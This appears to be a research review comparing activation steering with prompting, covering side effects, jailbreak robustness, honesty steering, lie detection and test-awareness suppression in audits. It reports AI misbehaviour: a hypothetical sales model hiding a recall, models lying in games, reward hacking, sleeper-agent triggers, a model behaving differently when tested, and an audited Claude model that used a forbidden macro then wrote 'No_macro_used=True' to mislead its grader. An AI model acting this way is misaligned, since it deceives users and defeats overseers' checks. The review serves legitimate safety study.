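AxBench mixes broad concepts with very specific ones, and how specific a concept is affects the ranking. In SteerEval, Xu and colleagues state each target as an intent, a strategy or an exact wording. They compare prompting with concept directions in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using eight targets at each of these levels of detail in each of four domains: personality, sentiment, language features and reasoning patterns.

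In one set of targets, the intent is for the model to repeat and elaborate instead of being concise, the strategy is to restate a point in other words right after making it, and the exact wording is "(i.e.,". A single sentence could meet all three targets, such as "The heater has been recalled (i.e., the maker wants it back)."

In that domain, with eight targets at each level of detail, difference-of-means steering on Gemma-2-9B scored 2.98 out of 4 for intent, 2.78 for strategy and 0.14 for wording. A written instruction scored 2.72, 3.03 and 3.21, respectively. Steering was better than the instruction at making the text generally redundant, but it almost never produced the required characters.

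The averages over all four domains show the same pattern. Each score is again a harmonic mean.

| Gemma-2-9B | Intent | Strategy | Exact wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Written instruction | 2.99 | 3.29 | 3.14 |
| Difference of means | 2.76 | 2.55 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 2.94 | 2.52 | 1.72 |

For exact wording, the difference of means was barely better than no intervention. The researchers chose the steering strength for each target using separate questions, and for most wording targets they picked the lowest available. The vector did not produce the wording often enough at any strength to make up for the damage to the text.

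A likely reason is that applying the same push at every token suits a quality that runs through a whole answer, such as enthusiasm, but works poorly for a phrase that should appear once, in the right place. RePS did better because its training rewards answers that contain the target, but its score also fell by more than a point from intent to wording.

SteerEval helps explain the results of AxBench, where many of the concepts are narrow because they come from sparse-feature labels. On broad intents, steering can compete with prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, difference-of-means steering scored higher than prompting for personality and language features, but for reasoning patterns it scored 2.04 on intent, compared with 3.08 for prompting. The reasoning gap was larger in the other two models.

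The developer's target of mentioning the recall when a customer asks about faults is narrower than honesty and closer to a strategy, and prompting was clearly ahead on average for strategies. Honesty is a broad intent, which would seem to favor steering, although the heater model's answers mislead through their selection of facts, and that may resemble a reasoning pattern more than a cheerful tone.

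### Stronger control from sparse features, at a price

Sparse features gave stronger control than prompting in one comparison. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. A user describes a behavior in words, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds the sparse features that distinguish them and calculates how far to change each one. The researchers asked two Llama models for 14 behaviors, such as being humorous or empathetic, as the models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and explained their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rated behavior and coherence out of 5.

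| Model and method | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, no intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, written instruction | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no intervention | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, written instruction | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
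| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than the instruction did, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger one. Some cases were much worse. Steering the 8B model to be educational and accessible lowered its accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of these losses came from answers too garbled to contain a choice, which were counted as wrong.

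The instruction barely affected the 70B model's average behavior score, which is odd for a model that usually follows instructions well. This is partly because exam questions already elicit some of the target behaviors, such as being professional and technical, so those scores had little room to rise. The exam format may also have weakened the instruction's effect. AxBench used prompts that another model wrote for the purpose, and a stronger prompt might have closed the gap here too.

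Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength, so their results don't show whether a weaker setting would preserve accuracy. They chose the default because customers get it without further tuning, and those customers would face the loss of accuracy.

### What these tests leave open

All of these experiments used models from 2024, and only Sprejer and colleagues tested one with more than 9 billion parameters. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for the strongest commercial models. Current models follow instructions better than Gemma-2-9B, which should help prompting. It is harder to guess from such small models whether steering also improves with scale.

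The target behaviors were mostly harmless, and success meant adding something to the text. Safety work more often requires stopping a behavior or limiting it to the right situations. One of the 14 behaviors in the Auto Steer study was being "misleading and ambiguous", but the researchers were trying to produce it. Success at producing a behavior is weak evidence that the same tool could prevent it.

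The judges were also models. In AxBench, their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between human raters, so they were adequate for that task but noisy. In SteerEval, the correlation was 0.87. But a mention of a bridge is much easier to recognize than deception. A judge without information about the recall would give the highest score to the reply that the heater passed every required inspection.

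For deception, the most serious limitation is that the prompting scores measure control over cooperative models, which had no apparent reason to resist the prompt. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and nothing in that training discourages them from mentioning a bridge or writing "(i.e.,".

A deceptive model may not cooperate with instructions. Suppose training rewarded the heater model for making sales. Its developer has probably already told it to be honest, so its behavior already reflects that instruction. A stricter instruction might help if the model had misunderstood the first one. But the model could also follow the stricter instruction literally, making only true statements while leaving out the recall. Or it could follow the instruction fully when it recognizes a test and ignore it with real customers.

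Steering depends less than prompting on the model following instructions, because the added vector changes the activations either way. This makes it worth trying on deception, but these benchmarks provide no evidence that it works there. Some steering methods may also rely on the model following instructions. Honesty directions often come from prompts that tell the model to be honest, and A-PSR learns directly from the effects of an instruction. If the model only appears to follow that instruction, the vector may represent appearing honest rather than being honest.

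To compare the levels on deception, researchers would need to start with a model that misleads users even when told not to, then measure how much adding each method to the instruction reduces the deception.

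## Does an intervention change only its target?

Suppose the developer finds a vector that makes her model mention recalls. She still needs to know what else it changes, and the answer depends on where she looks. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity.

An intervention has general specificity if it leaves fluency and unrelated skills, such as arithmetic, unchanged. It has control specificity if it also preserves behavior closely related to the target. For example, the heater model should still report no known faults when a heater has none. An intervention has robust specificity if it preserves that related behavior even on unusual or hostile inputs, such as messages from a customer who insists that a safe heater must be dangerous.

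Researchers have mostly tested general specificity, the easiest of the three kinds. Of 12 earlier evaluations that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight covered it, two at least partly covered control specificity, and none covered robust specificity.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker defenses

Goyal and Daumé steered four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal. They compared five methods: a difference of means, the weights of a linear probe, two directions learned by gradient descent (SSV and ReFT-r1), and partial orthogonalization, which is meant to preserve justified refusals. For methods with adjustable strength, they chose the setting that best got the model to answer harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones.

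They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests, both alone and combined with 25 jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Answers alarming but harmless requests (hard set) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 43% | 55% | 97% | 55% |
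| Difference of means | 58% | 48% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 75% | 55% | 87% | 25% |
| SSV | 22% | 47% | 98% | 36% |
| ReFT-r1 | 48% | 58% | 94% | 32% |
| Partial orthogonalization | 100% | 54% | 94% | 30% |

Four of the five methods reduced over-refusal on the hard set. None caused a statistically significant loss of knowledge in this model, and only the linear probe made its replies to plain harmful requests significantly less safe. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have approved most of these vectors. But every method reduced the share of jailbreaks that the model answered safely, by 19 to 30 percentage points. In the other three models, the share fell by 5 to 18 points.

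Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause by plotting the activations along their two main directions of variation. They found that harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones. A two-dimensional plot leaves out a lot, but it suggests a simple explanation. Suppose a model refuses whenever its reading along some direction exceeds 3. A plainly harmful request gives 6, one disguised by a jailbreak gives 3.5, and a harmless question about killing a Python process gives 3.4. If the developer lowers every reading by 1, the model answers the Python question and still refuses the plainly harmful request, but it also complies with the disguised one.

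This explanation isn't specific to steering, since a written instruction or fine-tuning that made the model generally more willing to answer could have the same effect. Goyal and Daumé compared only steering methods, so their results don't show that intervening at other levels would work better.

They found a similar pattern when they steered models to trust a supplied passage over their own memory. One example passage states that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of means raised the share of answers that followed such passages from 35% to 52%. Accuracy without any passage barely changed, at 49% before and 48% after. But when the passage was irrelevant, such as one about the 1996 championship, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. Across all models and methods, this loss ranged from 10 to 25 points.

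The training examples may explain much of it. Some questions had a passage to follow and others had no passage, but none had a passage to ignore. The vector could therefore come to represent using the passage, but the developer wanted the model to use it only if it was relevant. Adding irrelevant passages to the examples might help, though Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning a vector on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones.

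### Side effects across safety areas

Siu, Crispino and colleagues looked for side effects more widely in *SteeringSafety* (ICML 2026), a benchmark that covers nine areas of safety with 18 datasets. They tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on everything except the target:

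entanglement = √((Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²) / n)

Each Δ is the change on one dataset. Because the formula squares the changes, gains can't cancel losses as they can in SteerScope's composite. Large changes also count for more. For example, one change of 20 points and three of zero give an entanglement of 10, although the average change is 5.

The next table gives average entanglement in percentage points for three targets. Social behaviors here include sycophancy, favoring particular brands, posing as human and trying to prolong a conversation. Hallucination means making claims that contradict the supplied text or have no support.

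| Target of steering | Social behaviors | Moral judgment | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppressing refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Reducing hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Reducing bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Suppressing refusal had the largest effects, consistently making the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. But Siu and colleagues included that intervention as an attack, to test the safeguards. Intervening on the two protective targets had smaller but not negligible average effects. In the worst case across the benchmark, a social behavior degraded by 76%.

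Some side effects were hard to predict. When the researchers steered models to stop contradicting supplied text, Gemma's political answers moved left and Llama's moved right. Across models, these shifts reached 28% leftward and 25% rightward. In a separate experiment, steering improved Llama's moral judgment by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods that worked well also made the model more biased and more likely to make unsupported claims.

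Of 990 changes outside the target area, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and the rest were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, accounting for 84.3% of the sum of the squared changes. The social results are less certain than the others because they rest on about 110 prompts per behavior and a GPT-4o judge that agrees only moderately well with people.

Reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. But the models answered the main reasoning questions with a single token, so steering could still disrupt long solutions written out step by step.

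### Are sparse edits cleaner?

Changing one sparse feature might cause fewer side effects than changing a concept direction that mixes several ideas. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of this. Anthropic had recently made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up one feature, and wanted to know whether similar edits could reduce social bias. Durmus and colleagues tested a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" by having the model continue a sentence about a nurse (*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, 2024). The label doesn't make clear whether more of the feature should make the model less biased or just more likely to bring up gender.

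*Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a short summary on the DAIR.AI Academy website, reports mixed results from a study of 29 features. Steering a feature sometimes had effects outside its target, but steering one related to neutrality reduced bias along nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text.

*CorrSteer* (2025) provides more direct evidence that sparse edits can cause fewer unwanted changes. On the MMLU knowledge test, one version of its sparse-feature method corrected 697 of Gemma-2-2B's answers and made 182 correct ones wrong, so about 21% of the changes were harmful. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, and the share of harmful changes was about twice as large. A dense difference-of-means method also had a high share of harmful changes.

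The same sparse method had no such advantage on refusals. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, it corrected 16 answers and made 17 correct ones wrong. The damage was more extreme and widespread when O'Brien and colleagues clamped one sparse feature, which nearly halved a model's MMLU score.

Sparse and dense methods can also act at different locations in a model, which makes it hard to tell whether sparsity explains a difference in their side effects. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) edited sparse features of attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a layer reads from. They found that residual-stream edits disturbed later layers by one to two orders of magnitude more than query edits at the same layer. A sparse method that edits queries may therefore have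 smaller side effects mainly because of where it acts.

### Forecasting side effects

A developer can't test every behavior, so it would help to predict which ones a vector is likely to affect. Based on the earlier overlap example, a simple guess is that side effects will occur in behaviors whose directions have high cosine similarity with the vector.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on 67 behaviors in three models. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behavior, discarded the vectors that didn't change their target behavior, and steered with the rest at five strengths on 96 prompts. A separate model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviors.

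Each vector affected about 22 to 33 other behaviors on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model became more expansive or more terse, so many of the side effects were versions of the same change. However, about half of the significant side effects remained when the researchers removed that pattern.

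Similarity between directions predicted these effects poorly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several alternatives explained 23%. Part of the problem is that cosine similarity gives the same score whichever behavior is steered, while side effects often depend on which one is. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these.

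Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviors differently. They represent the behavior being steered by its vector v and the affected behavior by a probe r, which estimates from the activations how strongly the behavior is present. From ordinary, unsteered text, they also learn a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers after the point of steering. The forecast is

predicted effect = (Wv)·r

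Here Wv estimates what the vector becomes after passing through those layers, and the dot product measures how far it would move the probe's reading. For the effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction (increase or decrease) right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The method is much weaker at predicting the size of side effects. Some behaviors are easy to disturb whatever the developer steers, and a list of those behaviors identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. Predicted and measured profiles of side effects had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.39, whereas two halves of the measured data correlated with each other at about 0.8 to 0.9. A developer could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

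Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for apparently harmless traits, such as self-awareness, made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that this effect was larger when the vector overlapped with the refusal direction. Removing the overlapping part reduced the effect.

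These findings may be compatible. Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline requests, while the other study used jailbreaks. Overlap could also be one of several causes of damage. If so, removing it would help, but low overlap would not guarantee safety.

Predicting the side effects of steering sparse features may require a different method for each model. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured the effects of steering 300 features in each of four models and tried to predict them from simple statistics, such as how closely a feature's vector resembles others in the dictionary. The statistics had some predictive value in all four models, but the most useful ones varied. In GPT-2-small, choosing features that the statistics predicted would have few side effects made the effects more consistent and disturbed other features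 less. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the disturbance but did not make the effects more consistent.

### Is it the direction or the disturbance?

Pushing a model's activations hard enough in any direction changes what it writes. Before attributing a change to the concept a steering vector is meant to represent, researchers need to compare that vector with others that disturb the model without representing the concept. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three such controls for difference-of-means steering of seven behaviors in four models.

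Random directions of the same length test whether any vector of that length would have worked. Shuffled labels test whether the effect depends on the meaning of the examples. Raj shuffled the labels by reversing each pair of examples with probability one half before computing the vector.

The strictest control matches the total change in output. Two vectors of equal length can affect a model very differently, so Raj adjusted the strength of random directions until they changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. His measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has the form

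KL = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p and q are the probabilities that two versions of a model give each token v. It is zero when they agree on every token and grows as they diverge.

Across 109 combinations of behavior, direction and strength, the real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. All three kinds of control had average effects near zero, so the behavior changed because of the particular direction, not because Raj had disturbed the model in general.

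A vector's side effects can also depend on its direction. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, random directions changed the behavior scores by only about 0.007 points, a small fraction of the typical side effect. This suggests that most of the side effects came from what the vectors represented.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B and found that the controls also have weaknesses. Random directions were nearly at right angles to the concept direction, which makes them easy to outperform. Shuffled directions had the opposite problem because they often still contained much of the concept.

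Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of examples, and each pair differs by d plus some noise. If shuffling reverses 45 pairs and leaves 55 alone, the average difference is 0.1d plus some remaining noise. Rescaling that average to the length of the original vector may produce something close to d again. In Luo and colleagues' tests, about a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Every shuffled direction with a stronger effect than the real vector's average effect had a similarity above 0.80. Without those similarities, a reader might conclude that a meaningless vector had matched the concept vector, when the two partly shared the same direction.

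### Do better methods solve the problem?

Defenders of steering can blame these side effects on crude methods, and the choice of method does matter. In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), one method of steering refusal in a Llama 2 model raised capability scores by 1.5 points, while another lowered them by 11.3. Researchers have tried to reduce side effects by removing overlap between directions, steering only on certain inputs, and capping the loss of capability.

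Partial orthogonalization removes overlap. Let f be the direction for needless refusals and t the direction for justified ones, scaled to length 1. The method computes

v = f − λ(t·f)t

and projects v out of the activations. With λ = 1, v is at a right angle to t, so the edit should leave the model's reading along t unchanged at that layer. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, this method often lost less resistance to jailbreaks than the others, but it still lost between 9 and 25 points. One likely reason is that t came from plainly harmful requests, so protecting it did not protect whatever the model used to recognize disguised ones. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the other methods' training examples made little difference either.

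Gating, which applies the edit only to certain inputs, has had clearer success. O'Brien and colleagues clamped their refusal feature only when a classifier judged the prompt unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of unsafe prompts, up from 58.3% without steering, while refusals of safe prompts rose only from 6.0% to 9.1%. General knowledge scores fell by less than three points, and math scores did not fall.

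The gate limits the clamp's damage to prompts that the classifier flags, but it doesn't make the clamp itself more specific. A jailbreak that evades the classifier would also leave the model unsteered. Siu and colleagues found that gates reduced side effects for refusal and hallucination compared with unrestricted steering. For bias, however, the prompts resembled ordinary instructions so closely that the gate often applied the edit where it wasn't needed. Even with a gate, steering Llama against hallucination made it more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

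Raj tested explicit limits on how much ability a model could lose. For each vector, he chose the strength that changed behavior the most without lowering the score on any of three benchmarks by more than ε. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, science and common sense. To be cautious, he applied the limit to the lower end of each 95% confidence interval. He then kept that strength and repeated the tests on new questions.

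| Permitted loss | Steered settings chosen, out of 56 | Settings that passed on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Under the strictest limit, the best choice was often not to steer at all, and most of the remaining settings failed on new questions. Some of those failures may reflect conservative confidence intervals rather than a real loss of ability. With a limit of 3 points, nearly three-quarters of the settings passed.

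The limits protected only the abilities Raj had measured. Grade-school math was not among the three benchmarks, and accuracy on it fell by an average of 10.2 points with the 3-point limit. That test had 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings.

Steering also had an unexpected effect when the models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options. Sycophancy still rose and fell as intended, but hallucination got slightly worse even with vectors chosen to reduce it in two-choice questions. On a hallucination scale from 0 to 4, a blinded judge gave the unsteered models an average of 1.86 and the steered models about 2.08, whichever way Raj steered them.

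## Can deception be controlled from inside the model?

Deception is a harder target than refusal, partly because researchers use the word for at least four behaviors. The table shows what each would look like in the heater model.

| Behavior | What the heater model does | What a test has to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating a falsehood | Tells a customer that nobody recalled the heater | The facts |
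| Lying | Says the same thing, although it mentions the recall when it has no reason to hide it | What the model itself represents as true |
| Misleading in pursuit of a goal | Makes only true statements but leaves out the recall to win the sale | Whether the answer serves a goal by creating a false impression |
| Behaving differently when tested | Mentions the recall to auditors but not to customers | How the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real |

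These behaviors can occur separately, so an intervention may change one without changing the others. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates falsehoods from lies by asking for the model's view under neutral conditions and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate on this test, but not more honest.

A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had language models play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection by the other players, the crewmates. The models deceived mostly by equivocating and less often by lying outright. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used the same game to collect lies from crewmates, whose role is honest. They lied so rarely that all 1,616 examples came from models given an extra instruction to assert a specific falsehood.

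A model trained to say false things may not be lying. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, examined seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. For most of these families, it found only limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposedly denying. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might now represent the sky as green, or it might have learned to produce the sentence automatically. Making such a model say "blue" again would correct a falsehood but reveal little about how to control lying.

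### Steering toward honesty

Work on honesty directions began in 2023, when Zou and colleagues told a model to be honest or dishonest and found a direction that distinguished the two conditions with over 90% accuracy on new examples. The direction also responded when the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. They used it to make answers more or less honest. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) took a more bottom-up approach, copying attention head activations from a run where the model was told to be honest into a run where it was told to lie.

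Later studies tested steering on MASK. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread an honesty vector over many layers, with a strength at layer ℓ of

exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

If μ is 16 and σ is 4, the vector has full strength at layer 16, 61% at layers 12 and 20, and 14% at layers 8 and 24. Spreading the vector across layers raised honesty in all the models for which Góral and colleagues give figures, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.8% to 38.0%. Steering at a single layer was less predictable. It raised Mistral-7B's score from 18.9% to 40.7%, more than the spread-out version did, but made two Qwen models less honest. These scores may be slightly too high, because Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported averages over the whole benchmark, including that quarter.

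*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports higher scores in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its honesty direction came from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. Leaving out the mistake counted as dishonest. The researchers then steered only the tokens whose reading along the direction fell below a threshold. One version moved those readings to a fixed honest value, and another reflected them across the threshold:

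h′ = h + 2α(m − v·h)v

Here m is the threshold and v is the honesty direction. With α = 1, a token 2 below the threshold moves to 2 above it. Honesty on MASK rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed value and to 75.5% with the reflection. The fixed value reduced Llama's general abilities because much ordinary text also fell below the threshold. The reflection did less damage because it barely moves tokens just below the threshold.

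The same direction also affected behavior outside question answering. When the researchers steered only the impostors in Among Us, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the fixed value and 80% with the reflection. Win rates are indirect evidence, though, because impostors would also lose more often if steering made them worse at the game. The direction also helped an auditing agent find behaviors that models had been trained to hide. The agent succeeded in about 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

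*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares steering with a written instruction, which none of these figures does. The researchers told a Llama model to lie when answering 100 questions, with three phrasings of the instruction that they had not used to build their edit.

| Intervention | Answers making a clear false claim |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68.4% |
| Random weight edit of the same size | 66.5% |
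| Instruction to be honest | 55.7% |
| Best of 15 steering settings | 32.4% |
| Targeted weight edit | 8.3% |

Steering clearly beat the instruction to be honest here, unlike in the tests that asked models to mention a bridge. One likely reason is that the honesty instruction had to compete with an instruction to lie. The weight edit did better still, raising the share of correct answers from 32% to 92%.

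It is less clear whether the edit acts specifically on lying. The researchers built other versions of it from different examples and tested them on five models. The version built from orders to lie lowered the lying rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 22.2 points for one built from falsehoods in fiction and 18.3 for one built from falsehoods presented as mistakes. Fiction and mistakes aren't lies, so the edit probably suppresses false statements in general. It might not stop a heater model from misleading customers with true statements.

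The ranking may also change when the dishonesty comes from training rather than from an order in the prompt. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an Anthropic study of 32 deliberately dishonest models, in which the best techniques were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on generic examples of honest behavior. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied three Chinese models trained to censor certain topics. All three scored below 30% on honesty, and the best methods that work without access to the models' internals raised their scores considerably.

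### Detecting a lie and preventing one

Researchers have made more progress on detecting deception than on controlling it. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* examined models whose bad behavior appeared only after a certain trigger. A probe built from yes and no answers to generic questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", could detect when a prompt would set off the behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task. These probes caught cases that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning missed. A developer could use them to pause a training run, but Goodfire is still researching how to prevent the behavior.

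A detector may also work for the wrong reason. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In Llama-3.3-70B, 78 lies and 112 honest replies were all the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Any detector that separates them must use something other than the wording.

They first tried directions computed from the model playing deceptive and honest characters. The best one scored 0.721, meaning a randomly chosen lie had a 72.1% chance of getting a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing would score 0.5, but some random directions scored 0.733 or more. One character-based direction flagged 88% of the lies in the wider dataset but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was mostly detecting denials.

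Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge. They chose 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each one, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the range of random directions. It narrowly exceeded that range in Qwen but did not in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the subject matter.

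The character-based directions were also used to steer the model in 27 role-play scenarios where it had an unfavorable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding a direction toward the deceptive characters lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. So a direction that could not separate lies from identical honest denials still made the model more secretive, perhaps by giving it the characters' manner of speaking. The experiment doesn't show that steering in the opposite direction would make the model more honest.

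A direction that separates activations well can also fail to steer the model, as happened with linear probes in AxBench. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on wrong answers made their activations easy to distinguish from those of honest versions. But fine-tuning on unrelated data also left a strong trace in the activations, and steering along the direction that separated the fine-tuned models from the honest ones had no reliable effect on what the models wrote.

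### Features labeled "deception"

A developer working at the feature level might search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for features labeled "deception" and turn them down. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tried this in a game where the model secretly leads one team and is likely to lose if it says so. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

Most features with relevant labels stayed inactive while the models lied, including features for "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". In Gemma, only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The researchers then adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. The tool they used could stop the model from mentioning bananas, but even with a deception-related feature at its lowest setting, the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs.

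As with the two "green" features, the labels may describe only what activates these features. A feature for falsehoods in political speech probably fires on text about political falsehoods, but "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception. The study was also small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and its authors call the results preliminary.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success separating responses in an insider-trading scenario when they looked at unlabeled features together. However, they compared responses that carried out the trade with refusals, and the features that differed most between the two groups were about subjects such as securities regulation. Those features could distinguish the groups without representing deception.

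Many features together can detect lies if researchers have examples to train on. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a classifier that used 1,598 features with deception-related descriptions. On data like its training data, it caught most lies even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them meant flagging over 10% of honest answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that sparse features did not clearly improve detection over ordinary activations in Gemma-2-27B. The feature dictionary apparently contains the information needed to detect lies, but no single labeled feature lets a developer turn lying off.

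### Suppressing awareness of a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every honesty benchmark. Auditors can check for this by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and running the test again. If the suppression works and the model still behaves well, its good behavior probably did not depend on recognizing the test. If it behaves worse, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, it may have been behaving well because it recognized the test, or the suppression may have disrupted something else in the model.

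Anthropic used the method again before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, at every layer, the auditors subtracted the activations on a neutral prompt from those on a matched prompt saying the model was being tested. They then pushed the model away from the resulting directions during nine alignment tests. At the strongest setting, each added vector was a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle of the network, which generally left the text coherent.

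To know whether this works, auditors need a way to measure awareness that the model doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one with natural language autoencoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe each activation in ordinary text rather than as a list of features. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ, so the description has to carry information about the activation. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

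The training does not directly reward true descriptions, and many contain invented details. A description of a text about Korean history might name a source that does not appear in the text. General themes are more reliable than specific claims, especially when they recur over several tokens. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check with other methods.

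In one case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited them, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not. In a similar-looking case from Claude Opus 4.6, a rigged calculator returned 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. Further analysis showed that it had computed 491 before using the calculator, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

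Natural language autoencoders also helped agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in its reward system and conceal why. With them, the agents could find the cause without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from a later layer included individual biases but not the motive behind them.

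In ten of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, and both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

Steering away from awareness reduced these signs, as intended. Six of the nine alignment tests showed almost no sign of awareness to begin with, and in the other three, both stated and unstated awareness fell as the steering got stronger. But the auditors added vectors at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so the descriptions may partly reflect the added vector itself. A separate test avoided this problem by rewriting the prompts to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations tried, though several of the differences were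 within noise.

### Separating awareness from refusal

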